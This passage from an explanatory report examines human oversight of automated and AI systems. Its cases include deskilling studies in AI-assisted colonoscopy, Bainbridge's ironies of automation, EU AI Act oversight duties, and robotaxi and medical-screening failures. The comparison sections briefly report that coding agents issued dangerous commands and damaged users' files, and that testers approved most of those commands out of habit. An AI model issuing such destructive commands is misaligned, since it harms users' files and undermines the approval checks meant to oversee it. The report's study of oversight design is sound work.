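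- The person's accuracy may fall because of the rule itself. A clerk who reads only torn labels has a harder day than one who reads a mixture, so a test on mixed parcels may be misleading. If the clerk's accuracy on torn labels fell below 55%, the camera should handle them too.
- Asking costs more when people are busy. During the San Francisco blackout, a question that normally took seconds could leave a car standing in the road. At the depot, the camera should keep the torn labels if asking costs more than $3.50.
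- The machine can mistake a hard case for an easy one. A robotaxi that takes a closed freeway lane for an open one doesn't ask anybody.

Deferral also removes some of the evidence that would reveal these changes. Once clerks stop reading clean labels, nobody finds out how often the camera gets them wrong. An auditor can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample, like the 10% of cleared cases in the English eye-screening proposal. If a clerk at the depot checked 80 clean labels a day, they would find about 8 mistakes in five days normally, and 16 if the camera's error rate had doubled. At the same pace, finding one example of a fault that affects 1 case in 10,000 would take 125 days on average.

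### People who join in planning and execution

Designers who can't sort tasks beforehand often let people step in at any stage. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 248 people recruited online and a language-model assistant. For each of six everyday tasks, the assistant wrote a plan and then turned each main step into an action, such as a bank transfer, in a simulated environment.

Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both and the rest could do neither. These are the shares of tasks with a correct result for three of the tasks and for all six:

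| Task | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People helped where the assistant had a fault they could fix. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so the plan failed unless someone split that step. The plan for the trip to Japan was good, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked its actions sometimes noticed. The alarm plan was already correct, and people who edited it made it worse.

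These gains and losses largely cancelled out, and the overall differences were not statistically significant. Even with the best arrangement for each task chosen in hindsight, the average would have been only about 60%.

Most participants trusted plans whether they were good or flawed. Depending on the group, 75% to 97% of people trusted a good plan, but only 3% to 27% recognized that they shouldn't trust a flawed one. Editing didn't fix this, although 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one. People who took part in both stages also reported a heavier workload.

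He et al. conclude that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning. That is plausible, because people can see from an action what a step of the plan does. But checking actions significantly improved the share of correct results in only one of the six tasks. The assistant in the study also used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than today's models. A better model writes fewer flawed plans, so a person's edits are more likely to make a good plan worse.

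Participants in the experiment couldn't return to the plan once execution had begun. One suggested alternating between planning and testing. He et al. similarly propose that the assistant first simulate the whole task, so that people can see the result before deciding whether to step in.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Approvers, supervisors and handlers of exceptions are useful only if they can still do the work when it reaches them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself makes this less likely. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

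1. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, which is usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.
2. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. Someone who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again.
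3. The operator takes over when something is wrong, and so needs more skill than usual.
4. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but an emergency doesn't allow for that.
5. Watching is a poor substitute for doing. Even highly motivated people can't pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

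Bainbridge also describes a problem that more practice can't solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging those decisions and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

Some operators evidently disliked the job as well. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

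The proposed remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on a simulator, and automatic shutdown where stopping is cheap and simple. Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because people would stop trusting it. The same objection could apply to Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion to plant errors in a coding agent's work, though a few errors in a long job might not do much damage.

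### Do people lose the skill?

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives a precise definition of skill loss. In simplified form, the effect after t rounds of work is

λₜ = unaided performance after t rounds with help − unaided performance after t rounds without help

A negative λₜ means people have lost skill, or gained less than they otherwise would have. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person, so a good test needs a comparison group that never had the system.

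The colonoscopy study in which doctors became worse at finding growths without AI has no such group. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered four Polish centres in the three months before AI arrived and the three months after, when the software was on for some days and off for others. Doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI arrived, and in 22.4% afterwards on days when it was off.

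The fall in the detection rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the second period was much busier, with 1,382 examinations compared with 795, because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from the waiting list. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, so haste could explain part of the fall. The rate for the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections, while the change among the fourteen men was not statistically significant.

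The critics' objection about other measures of detection, which Margondai and colleagues report, is stronger for advanced adenomas than for adenomas overall. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost exactly the same, but the total number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a 20% drop, about the same proportion as in the main result.

If the fall is real, lack of practice probably didn't cause it, because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, far more manual work than Bainbridge recommended. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and motivated without it, which would be more a change of habit than a loss of skill.

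A Norwegian trial supports this distinction. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
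| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

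A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in examinations without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this robust evidence, but also notes that it came from a single centre and that the software's developers were on the research team. (The editorial describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, although every doctor in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.)

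The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) interprets the Japanese data less favourably. Without AI, doctors found more large adenomas and detected invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths. A steady adenoma detection rate could therefore hide a change in what doctors notice, although these findings don't show a loss of skill.

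There is stronger evidence that people who get answers from AI may learn less in the first place. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading. Participants did better while they had AI, but afterwards they did worse and gave up more often than those who had worked without it.

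How people use AI seems to matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the harm in those trials was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. It also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. In another, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked it to explain things. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

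These results fit another of Bainbridge's worries, that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills from years of manual work, and that their successors will never acquire those skills. A radiologist with 20 years of experience can probably handle the exceptions, but a trainee who sees only exceptions may never learn what an ordinary case looks like.

### Required oversight and who takes the blame

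Some laws require human oversight whether or not it improves accuracy. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene or override the system.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

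The list of abilities is sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically meet them at every decision. Bainbridge's argument implies that often nobody can. For example, a company could give a reviewer an override button and a course on automation bias, but send them a case every ten seconds, which is too little time to judge each one properly.

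Wilson and colleagues cite a harsher criticism by Ben Green, who studied government policies that require human oversight. Green argues that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The policies then let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer who approved the decision, even if that reviewer had no real chance of catching the mistake.

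A person who reviews decisions in name only can also weaken the rights of the people affected. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in EU data protection law cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing", which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer on paper. Regulators have partly anticipated this. The UK's Information Commissioner, for instance, requires human input to be "meaningful", but Wilson and colleagues say that organisations rarely explain how they achieve this.

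It can still be worth keeping a person even where doing so doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who has lost a benefit payment may want an official who can listen to them, explain the decision and change it, and a low average error rate doesn't give them that. A named person who must answer for a system also has a reason to object before the organisation installs a bad one. Bainbridge expected people to remain in high-risk systems partly because the public wouldn't accept such systems without them.

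Accountability doesn't require the same person to approve every case, though. At the parcel depot, reviewing every parcel instead of only those with torn labels would add 28 mistakes and $680 in costs each day. Few people would accept that to have a clerk answer for each parcel, though some might accept a similar loss of accuracy in criminal sentencing. An organisation can often avoid choosing between accuracy and accountability by making someone responsible for the deferral rule, the audits and the appeals. Unlike a reviewer with ten seconds per case, that person has time to think and the authority to switch the system off.

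The choice of role matters more as AI takes over the checking too. In a report on international research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They also warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself. An operator who can't verify it can't honestly vouch for individual decisions, but a manager can still answer for the choice to rely on the system and for how often people test it.

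## Which design principles hold in more than one application

A fix from one application is worth trying in another only if the same problem occurs there. More remote staff might have helped Waymo during the San Francisco blackout, but would not have helped the Thai nurses, who had poor lighting and slow internet.

Five causes account for most of the problems in the cases: a wrong model of the human, missing context, overloaded attention, approval out of habit, and a poor fit between the system and the work around it.

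### What went wrong in each case

| Case | What happened with real people | Main cause of any loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drone hunt | About as many captures as in simulation | No clear loss |
| Overcooked | Agents scored lower with people than with their own copies | Wrong human model |
| Disaster game | Players ignored many orders but rescued as large a share of targets as in simulation | Wrong human model |
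| Search robots | Finds waited while the supervisor steered | Overloaded attention |
| Robotaxis | Cars blocked streets while waiting for answers | Overloaded attention |
| Coding agents | Testers approved most dangerous commands | Habitual approval |
| Chest X-rays | The AI's predictions made radiologists no more accurate | Poor weighing of evidence |
| Thai eye screening | Patients with unreadable images had to travel | Poor fit with the work around it |
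| Breast screening | Radiologists found more cancers | No loss |

The chest X-ray experiment fits none of the five causes well. The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account but treated their own reading and the AI's reading of the same image as independent evidence.

Missing context made several cases worse, though it was never the main cause. Permission prompts showed a command but not what it would do, headquarters in the disaster game couldn't see why the planner avoided certain targets, and search-robot operators couldn't always tell what a robot was trying to do.

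A wrong model of how people behave is the best-established cause, if the best evidence for a cause is that removing it helps. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents given more varied training scored more than twice as high with unfamiliar partners. A disaster planner that expected refusals got none, while one that didn't expect them got some. Even this evidence is weak, because the Overcooked partners were programs and each disaster planner had only one session.

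Habitual approval is less certain. It could explain why testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but not why they missed most of them near the start. Perhaps they already had the habit, or didn't understand what the commands would do.

In the drone hunt and breast screening, which show no clear loss, a missing answer did little harm. The drone kept searching when the operator didn't reply, and in Germany a mammogram without a clear prediction went through ordinary double reading.

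### Seven principles against the cases

In the table below, "supported" means results from the case favour the principle, "contradicted" means they count against it, and "untested" means the case has no direct evidence on it. The marks show the direction of the evidence but not its strength, and some rest on a single episode. "Planner tests" covers the drone hunt, Overcooked and the navigation robot that asked an expert for help.

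| Principle | Planner tests | Disaster game | Search robots | Robotaxis | Coding agents | Medical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the work instead of having a person second-guess it | Supported | Untested | Contradicted | Supported | Untested | Supported |
| Ask about plans and exceptions, not every step | Supported | Untested | Supported | Supported | Contradicted | Supported |
| Give people a structured way to change a plan, and show the consequences | Untested | Supported | Untested | Untested | Supported | Untested |
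| Staff for simultaneous requests | Untested | Untested | Untested | Supported | Untested | Untested |
| Have a safe default when no answer comes | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Untested | Supported |
| Test with real users before fixing the role | Supported | Supported | Supported | Contradicted | Supported | Supported |
| Measure the person alone and the machine alone | Supported | Untested | Untested | Untested | Supported | Supported |

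**A safe default** has the widest support. Search robots that nobody was allowed to steer kept exploring and found most of the objects, while robotaxis that waited for an answer blocked the road. But the default has to suit the situation. The disaster planner treated anyone who hadn't pressed "accept" as available, even people already on their way to a target. In Thailand, referring every patient with a poor image was medically cautious, but it made people miss a day's work. A coding agent that stops when nobody answers keeps the user's files safe, though no study has compared this with other defaults.

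Testing with real users exposed problems in five of the six groups. Students in the disaster game refused to leave their partners, and nurses took photographs that the software couldn't grade. The exception is Waymo, whose confirmation requests had worked with real cars and staff in smaller outages. Tests with real users can still miss problems if they don't include severe conditions.

Asking people only about exceptions saves a lot of their attention. The navigation robot succeeded almost as often when its helper made under a third of the moves as when the helper made most of them. But in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people stopped slightly fewer unrequested actions when a model chose which actions they saw. The model showed them all the unrequested actions, but they approved almost half. The principle also fails if the machine doesn't recognise an exception, as when Waymo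 cars entered closed freeway lanes.

The search-robot result contradicts the principle of dividing the work, because the robots found more objects when operators could correct their routes. This is weak evidence, since most of the difference came from one pair of runs. The blackout is stronger evidence for the principle. Waymo's cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights even though, by the company's account, their own decisions were nearly always right. These requests amounted to second-guessing, and they filled the queue.

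**Changing a plan** helped in the disaster game when an operator ticked "keep" to protect a pair, but hurt when an operator sent players towards the radioactive cloud without a warning of the consequences. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes a far worse conflict between human and machine plans. In the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, software misjudged the angle at which the aircraft met the air and pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The software had no way to detect this conflict. A button or lever is therefore not enough for an override, because the machine may go back to its own plan.

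The support from coding agents is indirect. In some reports of damaged files, the prompt didn't show what the command would do, but nobody in those cases tried showing it. The experiment with robot arms is a reason for caution, because being able to edit a plan didn't help people get significantly more done.

Only the robotaxi case provides evidence of what happens when many requests arrive at once. The queue calculation would be the same in other applications, but whether another system needs the extra staff depends on what causes its requests.

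Wherever researchers measured the person and the machine separately, even in part, it changed what they could conclude. A person would have added almost nothing to the automated check on coding agents. In the drone hunt, researchers could tell how much the operators added only because they had also tested the drone alone. Waymo could have used a similar comparison at dark traffic lights to learn beforehand whether its confirmation requests were worth the wait.

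### Why tighter control gave opposite results

Players in the disaster game accepted 47% of the orders that came straight from the planner and 77% of those that headquarters had approved first. Requiring approval seems to have worked there, but it delayed the robotaxis and led people to approve many of the coding agents' requests almost automatically.

Part of the contrast comes from what "acceptance" involves in each case. A high acceptance rate among players suggests that the orders were reasonable, because a player who accepts one has to run across a lawn and find a partner. The same rate among developers is much weaker evidence, since they only press a key to accept a command.

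The approvers also had different jobs. Headquarters only had to coordinate the rescue, and the planner produced plans only on request. The planner proposed 45 orders in two half-hour sessions, an average of one every 80 seconds. Waymo's human agents couldn't choose when cars would reach dark intersections, and a coding agent interrupts someone who may be busy with something else.

Headquarters also had more to correct, and an approver who often finds something to change has a reason to keep reading. Headquarters changed or dropped 11 of the 45 orders, almost a quarter, while Claude Code users refuse about 3% of requests.

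Approval may still deserve little credit for the 77%, because the planner and the phone app changed between the trials too.

### The conditions for transfer

Whether a review step is worth copying depends first on how rare errors are and how long each decision takes. Ignoring harmless cases that the reviewer refuses by mistake, a review pays for itself if

p × d × H > w × t

Here p is the share of cases that are faulty, d is the share of faults the reviewer catches, H is the cost of a missed fault, w is the cost of the reviewer's time and t is the time per case.

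Human review is worth less when faults are rare, because there are fewer to catch and because people look less carefully for things they seldom find. Suppose a review takes 20 seconds and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, so each case costs 33 cents. If 1 case in 5,000 is faulty and a missed fault costs $10,000, a reviewer who catches 40% of the faults saves an average of 80 cents per case, more than the review costs. If the reviewer becomes less careful and catches only 10%, the saving drops to 20 cents and the review loses money.

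Time also limits what a person can understand. Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that a snapshot of a machine's state can be out of date within seconds, before the person has finished analysing it. A radiologist can study an image that doesn't change, but a drone supervisor needs a display that keeps updating.

The third condition is that the person has information the machine lacks. The drone's operator watched other cameras and could give the planner new information. Radiologists did better with a patient's clinical history, but not with an AI's assessment of the X-ray they had just read. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether this condition holds, because a person and a machine can both be accurate and still miss the same cases. Before copying a review step, a designer should measure what share of the machine's mistakes the reviewer catches. The coding agents' automated check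 caught only about 5% of the agents' mistakes.

The last condition is whether requests arrive together and whether they can wait. Search robots mostly get stuck for separate reasons, but a lost radio link could stop several at once. A developer running ten coding agents could get ten questions in a minute if a service the agents all use goes down. A screening programme can staff for the average day because mammograms can pile up overnight without harming anyone, but a robotaxi company can do this only if its cars have somewhere safe to wait.

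### Earlier guidelines and how researchers checked them

Designers have had general advice since at least 2002, when Christoffersen and Woods named two basic requirements in *How to make automated systems team players*. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when they see a need.

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) expanded this into *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*. They start from what people need to work together: an agreement to cooperate, predictable behaviour, a willingness to take direction, and shared knowledge. The challenges apply these needs to machines and add others, such as directing a partner's attention without overloading it and limiting the effort that coordination takes.

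Several of the challenges describe the later cases well. A player in the disaster game who got five orders in two minutes had to put a lot of effort into coordination and couldn't predict the sixth order. Klein and colleagues also describe automation that quietly compensates for ice on an aircraft's wing until it no longer can, so the crew takes over too late. They warn that the usual remedy, an alarm at a fixed threshold, tends to go off too early or too late.

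But the paper's argument is based on experience and theory, with no experiment. It has long served as a research agenda, and *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) still uses the ten challenges to set milestones.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known recent set of design principles. It reduces 168 recommendations from industry and research to 18 guidelines, such as "Support efficient correction". For the study, 49 design practitioners checked 20 popular products, including email, music and navigation apps, against the guidelines. They found 313 cases where a product applied a guideline and 277 where it broke one.

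That tests whether the guidelines are clear and relevant, but not whether people make better decisions with products that follow them. Even so, *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared sets from Google, Apple and Microsoft and found that only Microsoft's, the set discussed here, came with an explicit account of how its authors developed and evaluated it.

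The choice of products also shaped the list. Amershi and colleagues initially considered two guidelines, telling users when to take control and falling back on a human where appropriate. They found few examples of either in consumer products, so they merged both into a broader guideline about what to do when the system is unsure. They would probably have kept the two if they had surveyed robotaxis and screening programmes. They say that high-risk areas such as partly autonomous vehicles and robot-assisted surgery may need their own guidelines.

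*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) later tested the guidelines one at a time, using pairs of short stories about imaginary office software. In one story in each pair the product followed a guideline, and in the other it didn't. After exclusions, the researchers analysed answers from 1,043 people. Participants generally found the products that followed a guideline more useful, according to *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), which analyses the same surveys.

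Two of the 18 surveys failed because the stories didn't make the difference noticeable. One concerned telling users how often the system makes mistakes and the other showing them the consequences of their actions, which are two of the things an approver most needs to know. (The second guideline is about how a user's action changes the system's future behaviour, so it is narrower than showing what a plan will do.)

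Reading about a product is also very different from using it. In one survey, participants trusted a product more when the story said that an explanation was available but didn't give it. Li and colleagues warn that this could lead people to trust a system too much. They excluded health care and autonomous vehicles, which they thought experts should evaluate.

For newer AI agents, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, derived 14 principles from 106 papers and tried them out by evaluating nine agents themselves. This again tests whether designers can use the principles. One principle puts consistency ahead of accuracy, because people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. That makes sense for one person with one assistant, but in a fleet of cars with the same software, consistent behaviour causes hundreds of cars to send the same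 question at once.

### Has anyone tried the same intervention in several domains?

No published study appears to have tried one of the seven principles in several of these applications and measured the results. The closest recent attempt, *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), compares three arrangements in both academic advising and medicine: the expert works without AI, the AI contributes automatically, or the expert decides when to consult it. But the outcomes are ratings, such as how competent and honest the expert seemed and whether participants would return, so they can't show which arrangement leads to better advice or fewer medical errors.

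Cabrera and colleagues' older experiment with hotel reviews and birds is more informative because the same design helped or hurt depending on what people already knew. However, both tasks were small and done online.

Comparisons between separate studies are harder to interpret because the studies differ in so many other ways. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes the effects of AI advice on reliance and performance as "often mixed and inconsistent" across studies and contexts. Even for the narrower problem of how a robot should signal what it is about to do, Chiossi and colleagues write that general principles "remain elusive".

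### Checklists for a new site

A team that can't rely on general principles can at least learn from other teams' mistakes. Tian, Kirschbaum and colleagues, who organised a 2026 workshop on robots in real use, say that failures are common during deployment. Researchers seldom publish these failures, so new teams often repeat them. The organisers plan to release a guide to the phases of a deployment.

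Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) tried to write this knowledge down in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*. Its 48 topics are grouped by subject (the robot, the people or the public site) and by stage (before, during or after deployment). The six researchers drew on a combined 42 years of experience, then revised the list after interviewing six other experts. Teams can pick the topics that apply to them and add their own.

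Nobody has yet compared teams with and without the checklist, so its effect on failures is unknown, but its advice is specific enough to act on. For example, a robot with small wheels may do well on a museum's marble floor and badly in a cobbled square, so the team should visit the site before choosing a robot. A team that spent a morning in one of the Thai clinics would probably have noticed the bad light and the slow connection before any patient had to travel because of them.
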